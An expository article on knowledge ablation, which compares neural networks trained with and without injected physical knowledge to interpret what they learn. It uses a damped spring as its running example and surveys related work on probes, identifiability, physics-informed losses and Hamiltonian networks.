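# Ablating injected prior knowledge as a method for interpreting what neural networks learn

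## The idea of comparing networks with and without prior knowledge

Knowledge ablation is a method for studying what a neural network learns from data. A researcher builds a simulated world whose rules are all known and trains networks to predict it. Some networks receive part of the rules along with the training examples, while others receive only the examples. The researcher hopes that comparing the two groups will show what the second group learned from the examples alone.

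Prior knowledge here means true information about the world that reaches a network by some means other than ordinary training examples. Supplying this knowledge by any route is called injection. A network trained with injected knowledge is an informed network, and a matching network trained without it is an unaided network. Ablation means removing a piece of injected knowledge, training again, and measuring what changes.

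The method addresses a common problem in machine learning, where a network predicts well but nobody knows what it has learned. A very small example can show how this happens.

### A spring and a network that predicts it

A block sits in a shallow bath of oil, attached to a wall by a spring. Let $q$ be its distance from the resting position and $v$ its velocity. Two equations govern the motion (taking the block's mass as 1):

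$$q' = v, \qquad v' = -kq - cv.$$

These are differential equations. They give the rate at which a quantity changes, marked by the dash, and the quantity itself has to be worked out from that rate. The first equation only restates the definition of velocity. The second describes the forces on the block. The spring pulls it back in proportion to the stretch, with stiffness $k$, and the oil slows it in proportion to its speed, with damping $c$. If $k = 4$ and $c = 0.4$, and the block is released from rest at $q = 1$, then at that instant $q' = 0$ and $v' = -4$, so a hundredth of a second later the velocity is about $-0.04$. Repeating such small steps produces the whole motion, a swing back and forth that dies away. Together $q$ and $v$ make up the state, which determines all later motion under these equations.

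The rules also have consequences that neither equation mentions. The energy of the spring and block is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2$, and its rate of change works out as

$$E' = vv' + kqq' = v(-kq - cv) + kqv = -cv^2.$$

Energy therefore never rises, and without oil ($c = 0$) it stays constant. A forecast in which energy rises violates the physics, even if the motion looks plausible.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small network for the spring might take in $q$ and $v$, compute 32 intermediate values, and combine those into predictions of $q$ and $v$ a tenth of a second later. Each intermediate value, called an activation, is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, passed through a simple curve. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. This network has 162 adjustable numbers, including the constants.

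Training sets them. The simulator supplies thousands of pairs, each a state and the state that followed it. A loss function scores every prediction (marked here with hats) against the truth, for instance by squared error:

$$L = (\hat q - q)^2 + (\hat v - v)^2.$$

An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating until the loss stops falling. The network never receives $k$, $c$ or either equation, and none of the 162 numbers has a label when training ends.

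### What good prediction leaves open

For the spring there are several quite different ways to be right. Since its equations are linear, the exact change over a fixed interval $\Delta t$ amounts to multiplying the state by a table of four numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} q \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{t+\Delta t} = e^{A\Delta t}\begin{pmatrix} q \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{t}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -k & -c \end{pmatrix}.$$

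A network could predict perfectly by approximating that multiplication, without representing force or stiffness separately. It could also imitate the simulator's small steps. Within the range of the training data, it might do nearly as well by interpolating between past examples. The loss would be similar in all three cases.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied this system. They trained 25 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue a series of positions and velocities. Each series had its own spring stiffness and time step, so a network had to infer them from the earlier points. The networks continued the series accurately, even for springs outside the range of the training set, but their accuracy did not reveal their method. The researchers compared three candidates: a weighted sum over several past states,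 a truncated Taylor series, and the matrix $e^{A\Delta t}$.

For springs without friction, the evidence was strongest for the matrix. A linear readout recovered it from the activations with an $R^2$ of up to 0.84, against 0.66 and 0.67 for the quantities that the other two methods would need. ($R^2$ is the share of a quantity's variation that a readout accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) The researchers also replaced activations with ones reconstructed from the matrix alone, and 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. With friction, the evidence was much weaker. The readout score fell to 0.54, and the share of variation in the activations that the matrix could explain dropped from 0.78 to 0.16. So what a transformer learns is still fairly unclear, even for a system as simple as the block in oil.

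In larger systems, there are more ways for a network to predict well without understanding what it predicts. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes a network that approximates the motion of objects while violating the conservation of energy. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) separate three claims that people tend to conflate when they say "the model is accurate": that a network has learned the governing law, that its internal computation uses what it learned, and that this holds wherever the law holds, not just near the training data.

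Being able to read a quantity from a network's activations does not establish that the network's predictions depend on it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and could read the pendulum's energy from its activations with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then overwrote that energy signal with the value from a different state, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was only −0.01. Liao and Cao acknowledge that duplicate copies of the signal could hide some use from this test.

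Poor predictions can also mislead. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models on footage of an object hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake, using a loss that did not refer to physics. In one test, the object was released at 60 degrees. Five models followed the true motion when given two seconds of earlier footage, but only one did so from a single frame. A single frame does not show velocity, so a model can have learned the law and still fail because it does not have the object's full state. Overall scores for motion and appearance would not have distinguished this failure from a failure to learn the law.

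### The proposal of 2019

The idea of using known rules to study what networks learn came from a discussion of a different problem. In December 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, posted a question on an online alignment research forum about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Designers often have the reward function written out as code, but training uses it only by sampling: the program acts, the code returns a number, and the program adjusts. If another reward function returns the same numbers in every training situation but different ones elsewhere, the program can't distinguish which one its designers meant. Hubinger asked how else a known reward function could be used in training.

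The spring has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the second equation had a small extra term, so that it read $v' = -4q - 0.4v - 0.01q^3$. For stretches up to 1, the new term changes the spring's pull by at most a quarter of one percent, so training a network on such stretches would do little to favor either version. At a stretch of 20, the term doubles the pull. More samples from small stretches would help only slightly, whereas knowing the equation immediately identifies the right version.

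Hubinger listed some possibilities of his own. One was to put a copy of the reward function inside the network, which could query it at will. Another was to find out how a network internally represents the reward and then force that representation to match the actual reward.

Ryan Blough's answer pointed to neural differential equations, which combine networks with equations of the kind above. Blough granted that this did not address the sampling question head-on. The appeal was that a model need not start from nothing when people already know part of its environment's structure: someone could supply Maxwell's equations, for example, and the model would have electromagnetism from the outset. Blough then added a further thought. If equations can carry information into a network, one can compare that network with another that never received it. The proposal had three steps:

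1. Construct an artificial environment that a set of differential equations specifies completely.
2. Train networks on that environment, one for every combination of those equations.
3. Compare all of these with several control networks that receive no equations.

For the spring, the informed networks have the first equation, the second, or both, and the controls have neither. Each additional equation doubles the number of combinations.

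Blough's answer was a sketch. Blough began by admitting to not knowing what the procedure would be, reported no experiment, and did not specify how to supply an equation, what to measure in the comparison, or how to interpret the result. But the answer gave known information a different purpose. Hubinger wanted to put it into a network to make the network behave better, while Blough's comparison uses it to study the network that did not receive it.

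### Retraining without knowledge and deleting parts

The word "ablation" already has two uses in machine learning, and the method here is easy to confuse with one of them. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, trace the term to Newell, who proposed removing components from a complex system and observing how its performance changes. In work on interpretability, it usually means altering a network that has already been trained. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the standard version, also known as knockout, in which a researcher sets an internal element to zero or to its average value and observes how the output changes. In the spring network, that could mean fixing one of the 32 activations at zero and checking whether the forecasts get worse.

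In knowledge ablation, the researcher trains a new network of the same size on the same examples but without the equation, rather than altering the finished network. This shows whether the examples can make up for the missing knowledge, whereas knockout shows what one particular trained network depends on.

Those two questions can have very different answers, as the object detector DETR shows. When its designers trained it with the entire encoder removed, the stage that processes image features, average precision fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Other changes lowered it by up to 8.2 points. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder's attention layers to be the least sensitive of the parts they planned to damage. But when they zeroed half of the relevant weights in a trained DETR, damage to the encoder caused the largest loss, 39 points on a measure of how well predicted boxes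 overlap the real ones. The two experiments used different measures and removed different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The reversed ranking still makes sense, because a network can learn to compensate for a missing part only if the part is missing during training.

Hütten and colleagues also observe that researchers mostly run ablations before training to justify a design, by showing that a new module is worth including. Knowledge ablation uses the same procedure to interpret what a network learns, a purpose closer to that of surgical ablation.

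### The hoped-for inference and the main doubt

Suppose a researcher trains two networks to predict the motion of a damped spring and gives only one of them the equation $v' = -kq - cv$. If both make the same forecasts, even far outside the training data, perhaps the unaided network learned the equation on its own, but the informed network might also just not be using it. If the energy decays as it should in the informed network's forecasts but drifts upward in the unaided network's, the unaided network probably lacked something that the equation provides.

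A more basic worry is that supplying knowledge may change what a network learns instead of revealing it. The informed network is trained separately, under different pressures, and may arrive at a different solution. A difference between the two networks would then reflect the effect of the injection and provide little evidence about what the unaided network learned.

Examining only a network that was given prior knowledge can mislead us about what networks learn without it. In one of their experiments, Liao and Cao trained networks on a simulated wave. When a network had learned to predict the wave's next state, they could read the energy from it with an $R^2$ of only 0.13. When the training target rewarded energy directly, the $R^2$ was 0.99. Anyone who examined only the second network would conclude that networks learn about energy from waves, but the training target had put it there. The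 comparison is still useful because the 0.99 shows that the readout can find energy in a network of this kind, which makes it harder to dismiss the 0.13 as a measurement fault. But the evidence about what the unaided network learned comes from examining that network, and the informed one serves as a check on the readout.

Knowledge injected into one part of a network can also change other parts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to forecast planetary orbits and had some of them estimate angular momentum as a side task. With the side task, the mean squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 squared astronomical units, although results without it varied widely between runs. The forecast does not use the side task's output, so the extra target must have changed the part of the network that predicts positions. This change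 is useful for forecasting, but it makes the informed network a poorer guide to what a network learns without the added knowledge.

Even an assumption that contains no equation can have this effect. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, varied how much of a planet's past path a transformer received as input. With a long window, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. With a short window, it developed a representation of gravitational force, as in Newton's account. What a transformer learns from orbits therefore depends on the length of the window.

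## Building an environment whose rules are fully known

Before training starts, a researcher chooses the length of a transformer's window, which variables make up the environment's state, what rule updates them, which of them the network observes, how to sample the training examples, and which conditions to hold out for testing. Even when the researcher knows every rule, these choices affect what a network has to learn and what anyone can conclude from it.

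### From the state to the held-out tests

For the block in oil, the state is $q$ and $v$, and the rule is the pair of equations. The stiffness $k$ can be a constant in the rule if every training example uses the same spring. If stiffness varies between examples, $q$ and $v$ alone no longer determine what happens next, so the state must also include $k$.

A crude method of advancing the equations in time also changes the physics. With the simple 0.01-second steps described earlier, each step multiplies the energy of a frictionless spring by $1 + k\Delta t^2$, which is 1.0004 when $k = 4$. After ten seconds the spring has gained 49% in energy, although the equations keep it constant. A network could learn this simulator's rule perfectly and appear to have missed the conservation of energy. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025)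 kept such errors tiny with a more accurate solver, set to a relative tolerance of $10^{-10}$.

The observation is the part of the state that the network receives. Duthé and colleagues supplied positions and withheld velocities. For a single block, this removes little information, because two successive positions make up for the missing velocity. They then coupled two blocks, which gives a state of four numbers, and let the network observe the position of only one. The network reproduced the system's two vibration frequencies with a window of four positions, but not with three. A longer history can therefore compensate for hidden variables. In the orbit experiments of Christou and colleagues, the simulator stored masses and velocities, but the transformer received only positions, rounded to bins about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). With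 that rounding, even a network that had the exact law would make small errors.

Sampling determines which states the network is trained and tested on. Kantamneni and colleagues generated 5,000 series of 65 steps for their frictionless springs, with starting positions and velocities between −1 and 1 and natural frequencies between $\pi/4$ and $5\pi/4$ radians per second. They reserved frequencies above and below that range for testing, so their test required extrapolation. Christou and colleagues tested orbits with eccentricities (a measure of elongation) of 0.45 and 0.75, both inside the training range, so their test shows how well a network handles elongated orbits but not whether it extrapolates. Their paired test sets differed in one parameter and kept all the other random draws the same, which makes a change in error much easier to trace to its cause.

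The held-out conditions matter for a mathematical reason. In *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, Morina and Holler (2024) studied physical models in which a neural network supplies a missing component. Under their assumptions, complete and noiseless measurements uniquely determine the true dynamics on the states that the data visit. On other states, the learned dynamics depend on the regularisation, which is the preference for some solutions over others that the researcher builds into the fitting. A test far from the training data therefore measures a network's inductive bias at least as much as how well it has learned the law.

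### What different environments make checkable

With a physics simulator, researchers can check quantities such as energy, and for simple systems like the spring they can also compare the network's forecast with an exact solution. But most simulators are approximations, so a small discrepancy may come from the solver instead of the network.

In a board game, a program can list every piece and every legal move without numerical error. But a network that predicts legal moves may not need information about every square. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless for the next prediction if some optimal predictor does not compute it. In Othello, the contents of a square are useless in this sense if they don't affect which moves are legal, so two different boards can have the same correct prediction.

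Small random processes, often with three hidden states and two or three symbols, are the least realistic of these environments. But the researcher can calculate the exact probability of each next symbol, and therefore the lowest loss any network could reach. The researcher can also calculate what an ideal observer would conclude about the hidden state after any sequence of symbols.

### Predicting a spring without a force

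Knowing the equations that generated the data does not settle what a good predictor must represent. Take a block of mass $m$ on a spring without oil. Its position follows $q(t) = A\cos(\omega t + \varphi)$, where $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$ is the natural frequency and the release fixes $A$ and $\varphi$. The identity $\cos(a+b) + \cos(a-b) = 2\cos a\cos b$, with $a = \omega t + \varphi$ and $b = \omega\Delta t$, gives

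$$q(t+\Delta t) = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,q(t) - q(t-\Delta t).$$

For $k = 4$, $m = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, the coefficient is $2\cos 0.2 = 1.9601$. A block that starts from rest at position 1 is at 0.9801 a tenth of a second later. The formula predicts that its next position is $1.9601 \times 0.9801 - 1 = 0.9211$, which matches the physics exactly. Perfect prediction needs only this coefficient, not force, velocity or energy. A network can work out the coefficient from any three consecutive positions, provided the middle one is not zero.

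Oil adds a second coefficient. Let $\gamma = c/2m$ and $\omega_d = \sqrt{k/m - \gamma^2}$, and suppose the friction is weak enough for the block to swing. Then $q(t) = e^{-\gamma t}p(t)$, where $p$ is a frictionless oscillation at frequency $\omega_d$. Substituting this into the formula above gives

$$q(t+\Delta t) = 2e^{-\gamma\Delta t}\cos(\omega_d\Delta t)\,q(t) - e^{-2\gamma\Delta t}\,q(t-\Delta t).$$

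With the earlier values, $k = 4$ and $c = 0.4$, the coefficients are 1.9217 and 0.9608. Applied to the positions 1 and 0.9803, they again give the true value, 0.923.

This recursion explains why, in experiments by Duthé and colleagues, a transformer reduced to a single attention head reproduced the oscillation of one spring but not another. An attention head forms a weighted average of past inputs. Its weights are always positive, and the output layer multiplies the average by a single number, so both past positions enter the forecast with the same sign. For a spring with $k = 2000$, $m = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, sampled every 0.04 seconds, the recursion multiplies the two past positions by −0.428 and −0.980. The signs match, and the network reproduced the oscillation. With $k = 500$ the multipliers become 1.240 and −0.980, and the network failed until Duthé and colleagues added a second head. Sampling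 the first spring every 0.02 seconds would also have made the first multiplier positive, so whether this network can represent a spring depends partly on the sampling interval.

Orbits also have rival descriptions, such as Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often predict reliably with internal variables that do not correspond to the natural variables of the system.

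### Testing rival methods on trained networks

Several methods can predict well, so a researcher needs a way to find out which one a network uses. Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for the quantity that a candidate method requires. It should be readable from the activations, and networks that encode it better should predict better. It should also account for most of the variation in some of the activations, and changing it should change the output in the expected way.

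They developed these criteria on the simpler task of predicting $y = wx$ from examples, and found that even there a network can predict $y$ without computing $w$. Given one known pair $(x_1, y_1)$, it can compute $w$ as $y_1/x_1$ and then $y_2$ as $(y_1/x_1)\,x_2$, or it can skip $w$ and compute $y_2$ as $(x_2/x_1)\,y_1$.

For frictionless springs, the matrix $e^{A\Delta t}$ did best on all four criteria. The correlation between how well a network encoded the method and how accurate its forecasts were was 0.89 for the matrix, 0.73 for the weighted sum over past states, and 0.74 for the Taylor series. The researchers also rebuilt activations as if the time step or frequency were different, and the forecasts followed the change most closely when the activations were rebuilt using the matrix. The other two methods still scored well above zero on readability, but this may be a side effect of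 encoding the matrix, because artificial activations made from the matrix alone gave similar scores.

For frictionless springs, the time steps ranged up to a full period of oscillation, which helped to separate the candidate methods because the weighted sum and the Taylor series are inaccurate over steps that long. With friction, Kantamneni and colleagues capped the step at one thirteenth of a period so that the motion would not die away too soon. The approximate methods work well at these short steps, and the weighted sum's readout score of 0.51 was close to the matrix's 0.54. All three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The researchers suggest that the networks may have used a method not on their list, and the shorter steps make that more plausible.

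Their list did not include the two-step recursion, which is exact at any time step. Its coefficient, $2\cos(\omega\Delta t)$, is the sum of the matrix's two diagonal entries, so a linear readout that recovers the matrix also recovers the coefficient. So the evidence for the matrix, though fairly good, does not exclude the recursion.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Enough observations of a spring's position determine its state, but the history of a random process may leave its state uncertain, in which case the best predictor has to use probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1). Its hidden state is its place in the cycle. If an observer joins at a random moment and sees a 1, it is twice as likely to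 be the fixed 1 as the result of the coin flip. The observer should therefore give probability 2/3 to a coin flip coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

These probabilities form a belief state. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the current belief, the belief after seeing symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

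Two different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. An observer who has seen nothing assigns probability 1/2 to a 0, and so does one who has seen a 1 and then a 0. If the next symbol is a 0, the second observer can be certain that a 1 will follow, but the first can assign that only probability 2/3. A predictor that treats the two beliefs as the same may therefore predict later symbols less accurately.

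Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such processes and found the beliefs in the activations. In one process the possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear readout recovered its shape. Another process has 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical next-symbol predictions. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. This result required activations from all layers together. A transformer can predict well without representing the beliefs linearly, because it can reread its whole history at each step. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without such a representation.

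Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the finding to six existing language models, which they prompted with symbols from 40 processes. The best linear readouts reached an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, and pushing the activations towards a different belief shifted the predictions accordingly. They also warn anyone designing an environment about processes like the one with the fractal, where each belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so no linear readout can show which of the two a network represents. They designed 30 of their processes themselves, and in many of these the beliefs and the probabilities differ enough to tell apart.

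A network can represent the correct belief exactly in more than one way. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent three-state processes in parallel and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols. A belief over all combinations of hidden states varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 and lose no information. In the trained transformers, 95% of the variation in activations lay in 11 dimensions, close to the separate form. The generating rules allowed both forms, so the preference came from the networks' inductive bias. The researchers then replaced some symbols with noise, so that separate beliefs did lose information. The networks still used the smaller form early in training, and expanded it later when the noise was heavy.

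For some processes, the states a researcher has in mind may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a process that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate. Although the networks ran on ordinary computers, their activations matched a compact description from quantum theory.

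### What the data cannot reveal

A quantity is identifiable if environments that differ in it always produce different observations. The spring's stiffness $k$ is not identifiable from positions. Its law is $mq'' = -kq$, or $q'' = -(k/m)q$, so positions determine only the ratio $k/m$. A spring with $k = 4$ and $m = 1$ moves exactly like one with $k = 8$ and $m = 2$. If stiffness and mass both vary in the training data, a probe for $k$ can succeed only to the extent that $k$ correlates with $k/m$, and its failure would not be evidence of a flaw in the network. Energy is not identifiable either, because positions determine only energy per unit of mass. Applying a known constant force $F$ would make $k$ identifiable, because the force shifts the resting position by $F/k$.

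Sampling positions every $\Delta t$ can hide even the ratio, because frequencies $\omega$ and $2\pi/\Delta t - \omega$ look the same. At 25 samples per second, the stiff spring of Duthé and colleagues, which oscillates 7.12 times per second, is indistinguishable from one that oscillates 17.88 times per second and is more than six times as stiff. Sampling at shorter intervals or observing velocity removes the ambiguity.

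The form of the law may be uncertain as well. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, give the example of a solitary wave that satisfies two different wave equations, so no amount of data from that wave can distinguish them. They prove that a solution determines a linear equation uniquely if and only if the candidate terms are linearly independent on that solution. For a polynomial equation to be unique, the terms must not satisfy any polynomial relation.

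A single swing of the frictionless spring meets the linear condition and fails the polynomial one, because energy conservation is a polynomial relation. With $k = 4$, $m = 1$ and a release from rest at $q = 1$, the motion always satisfies $v^2 + 4q^2 = 4$. The law

$$v' = -4q + \lambda(v^2 + 4q^2 - 4)$$

therefore fits the swing perfectly for every value of $\lambda$. A second release, from $q = 2$, exposes the extra term, which then equals $12\lambda$. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a more sweeping result, from *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025): in general, data reveal a system's governing equations only if the system is chaotic. Regular motion like the spring's needs either varied releases or assumptions about the form of the law.

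Supplying part of the law does not always help. Suppose a researcher builds in friction as $-cv$, with $c$ unknown, and lets a network learn the remaining force as any function of $q$ and $v$. *A Unified Framework for Simultaneous Parameter and Function Discovery in Differential Equations* (2025) shows that the data cannot separate two such parts without further constraints, because the learned function can compensate for any error in $c$.

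### Checks to make before training

The researcher can easily check all of this in advance by changing each parameter in the simulator, alone and in combination, and seeing whether the observations change. If doubling both $k$ and $m$ leaves every observed position the same, the analysis should use $k/m$.

The next task is to list every exact way to make the prediction that anyone can think of. For the frictionless spring with positions and velocities observed, the list includes the matrix and the two-step recursion. Approximate methods that are accurate at the chosen time step also belong on the list.

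The researcher then runs these rival predictors on the held-out conditions to see whether their forecasts differ. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) measures the distance between two equations by the largest separation between their solutions over a set of starting conditions, and the same idea works for predictors. For the spring, a sudden kick separates the matrix from the recursion, while unseen stiffnesses do not because both methods are exact at every stiffness. Suppose the spring has $k = 4$, $m = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, and a kick raises its velocity by 1 at the moment of the latest observation. The matrix uses the new velocity and correctly shifts the predicted next position by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin 0.2$, or about 0.099. The recursion uses only positions, which have not yet changed, so it misses the whole shift. This test can tell the two methods apart if the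 networks' ordinary errors are well below 0.099; otherwise, the researcher needs a harder kick.

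## Ways of giving a network prior knowledge

If the environment is the block in oil, a researcher can inject its second equation, $v' = -kq - cv$, in several ways. The researcher can feed the network a number computed from the equation, train the network to output such a number, penalise predictions that break the equation, or build part of the equation into the model. Each method also changes something besides the knowledge, such as the network's size or the number of labels per example. It may also build in structure that researchers can't later count as learned.

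For the spring, the unaided network can be the earlier one with 32 activations and 162 adjustable numbers.

### Extra inputs

If stiffness and damping vary between training springs, the researcher can supply $k$ and $c$ as inputs alongside $q$ and $v$. If every spring has the same $k$, that input is constant, and the network's learned parameters can account for it instead.

Another option is to supply the acceleration, $a = -kq - cv$. When $k$ and $c$ are fixed, any weighted sum that includes $a$ reduces to one that doesn't:

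$$w_1 q + w_2 v + w_3 a = (w_1 - kw_3)\,q + (w_2 - cw_3)\,v.$$

The unaided network can therefore compute everything the informed one can. The extra input may still change how quickly the network trains and which solution it reaches, so any difference between the two networks would come from how easily they train. When $k$ and $c$ vary, $a$ also carries information that $q$ and $v$ lack.

To remove the knowledge, the researcher either deletes the input and its 32 weights or sets the input to a constant, which preserves the network's size. A probe for $a$ will usually succeed on the informed network even before training, because the random starting weights pass the input along. Therefore, only the network's use of $a$ can count as learned.

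### Extra targets and extra examples

The researcher can instead add a third output for the energy $E$, with its own term in the loss:

$$L = (\hat q - q)^2 + (\hat v - v)^2 + \mu(\hat E - E)^2.$$

The weight $\mu$ sets how much the energy error matters. The energy output is a weighted sum of the 32 activations plus a constant, so if the network predicts energy well, a linear readout of energy exists by construction. That explains the near-perfect energy readout in Liao and Cao's wave experiment. The angular-momentum task that Christou and colleagues gave their orbit networks is also an extra target.

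Deleting the energy output removes 33 parameters, while setting $\mu$ to zero keeps them but leaves them untrained. Either way, the network loses one label per example, and the energy error no longer affects the activations that the energy and forecast outputs share. If the informed network forecasts better, the reason could therefore be richer supervision of almost any kind rather than energy in particular.

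Knowledge can also enter as additional examples. Von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage, in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, tested this on a toy three-class problem. They added samples that represented prior knowledge, either during ordinary training or before it, and varied the distance between these samples and the rest of the data. The samples greatly improved accuracy on unusual test data, especially when they lay close to that test data. A researcher could use the spring's equation to generate exact examples at a stretch of 20 when the ordinary data stop at 1. An informed network would do well at 20 even if it only interpolated between examples.

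### A penalty for breaking the equation

Physics-informed neural networks use the equation in the loss. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, describe this as a soft constraint, because the network can violate the equation at a price. In the usual form, the network takes a time $t$ and outputs the position $\hat q(t)$. For one swing of the spring, the loss is

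$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat q(t_i) - q_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(\hat q''(s_j) + c\,\hat q'(s_j) + k\,\hat q(s_j)\bigr)^2.$$

The first sum compares the network's output with $N$ measured positions. The second is zero if the output obeys the equation at $M$ chosen times, where no measurements are needed. Since the network is a formula, a computer can differentiate it exactly to get $\hat q'$ and $\hat q''$.

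A network that predicts the next state from the current one needs a different penalty. Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, compare the predicted change with the average of the rates before and after the step. For the spring, their formula gives two residuals:

$$r_q = \frac{\hat q - q}{\Delta t} - \frac{v + \hat v}{2}, \qquad r_v = \frac{\hat v - v}{\Delta t} + k\,\frac{q + \hat q}{2} + c\,\frac{v + \hat v}{2}.$$

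The loss has an added term, $\lambda(r_q^2 + r_v^2)$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes both equations, and dropping $r_v^2$ removes only the second. Neither change affects the network's size or its labels, so this looks like the cleanest ablation available.

But a physics penalty can help just by discouraging erratic solutions, which many penalties without physics also do. Farazpay and Bora tested for this on five equations that describe how a quantity spread along a line changes. They gave the physics penalty and a set of generic alternatives, such as penalising large weights, the same tuning budget. With a network of fixed width and complete data, the physics penalty cut the error for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, by a factor of 3.4, so the gain was more than generic regularisation.

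With the widest networks, the penalty still reduced errors by factors of 2.5 to 3.5 for the three nonlinear equations. Of the two linear equations, it was unclear whether the penalty helped with one, and it increased errors for the other. Farazpay and Bora suggest that a large network can learn any linear rule from data alone, so the penalty adds little. The damped spring is also linear. If the penalty made no difference to a large network's forecasts of the spring, that would fit this explanation, although five equations are not much evidence for it.

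The penalty can also inject a slightly false equation. When Farazpay and Bora made the grid too coarse for the nonlinear equations, the true solution no longer satisfied the residual, and for two of those equations the penalty made errors five to six times larger than the generic baseline's. The spring has a milder version of this problem. With no friction and $k = 4$, a network that made both residuals exactly zero would oscillate 0.33% too slowly at $\Delta t = 0.1$ and 7.3% too slowly at $\Delta t = 0.5$. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) calls the gap between the true solution and the supplied constraints "physics inconsistency".

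The residuals can also differ greatly in scale. With $k = 2000$ and $\Delta t = 0.04$, an error of $\varepsilon$ in $\hat q$ adds $1000\varepsilon$ to $r_v$ but only $25\varepsilon$ to $r_q$, so a shared $\lambda$ enforces the force law far more strongly than the definition of velocity. *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025) calls this kind of imbalance a persistent challenge.

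A penalty trains the network to have small residuals at the penalised points, but it does not guarantee that the network represents any particular variable internally. A long rollout or a region without the penalty is therefore a better test of what the network learned than the residuals at those points.

A simulator can also bring known rules into training. Flux's *Differentiable Control Problems* describes a network that aims a simulated trebuchet. The network chooses a counterweight and a release angle, the simulator computes the distance, and the training algorithm differentiates through the simulator to find how each choice affected that distance. On a pole-balancing task, this approach needed about five attempts instead of the hundreds typical of reinforcement learning. It is one answer to Hubinger's question about using a known reward function for more than samples. The ablated version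 would train on the reward numbers alone.

### Symmetry built into the architecture

A spring behaves the same way in mirror image. If $q$ and $v$ both change sign, so does the next state. The small network always has this symmetry if its activation function changes sign with its input, as $\tanh$ does, and the researcher deletes its bias terms, leaving 128 of its 162 parameters. Restoring the other 34 removes the knowledge but also increases the network's capacity. The symmetric network correctly predicts that a block at rest at $q = 0$ stays there, whatever its weights.

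### The Hamiltonian network

Conservation of energy takes more work to build in. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did it with a formulation of mechanics from the nineteenth century. It describes the state by the position $q$ and the momentum $p = mv$, and derives all motion from one function $H(q, p)$, the Hamiltonian:

$$q' = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad p' = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

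For a mass on a spring without damping, $H$ is the energy, $p^2/2m + kq^2/2$. Its slope in $p$ is $p/m$, the velocity $v$, and its slope in $q$ is $kq$. Hamilton's equations therefore give $q' = v$ and $p' = -kq$, the correct equations of motion.

In a Hamiltonian network, a neural network takes $q$ and $p$ and outputs the single number $H$. A computer differentiates this output with respect to the two inputs, and training makes the slopes match the observed rates of change:

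$$L = \left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - q'\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} + p'\right)^2.$$

To forecast, a numerical solver follows the predicted rates from a starting state. Along any path it follows,

$$H' = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\,q' + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\,p' = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

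Apart from solver error, the network therefore conserves $H$ whatever its weights are, even before training.

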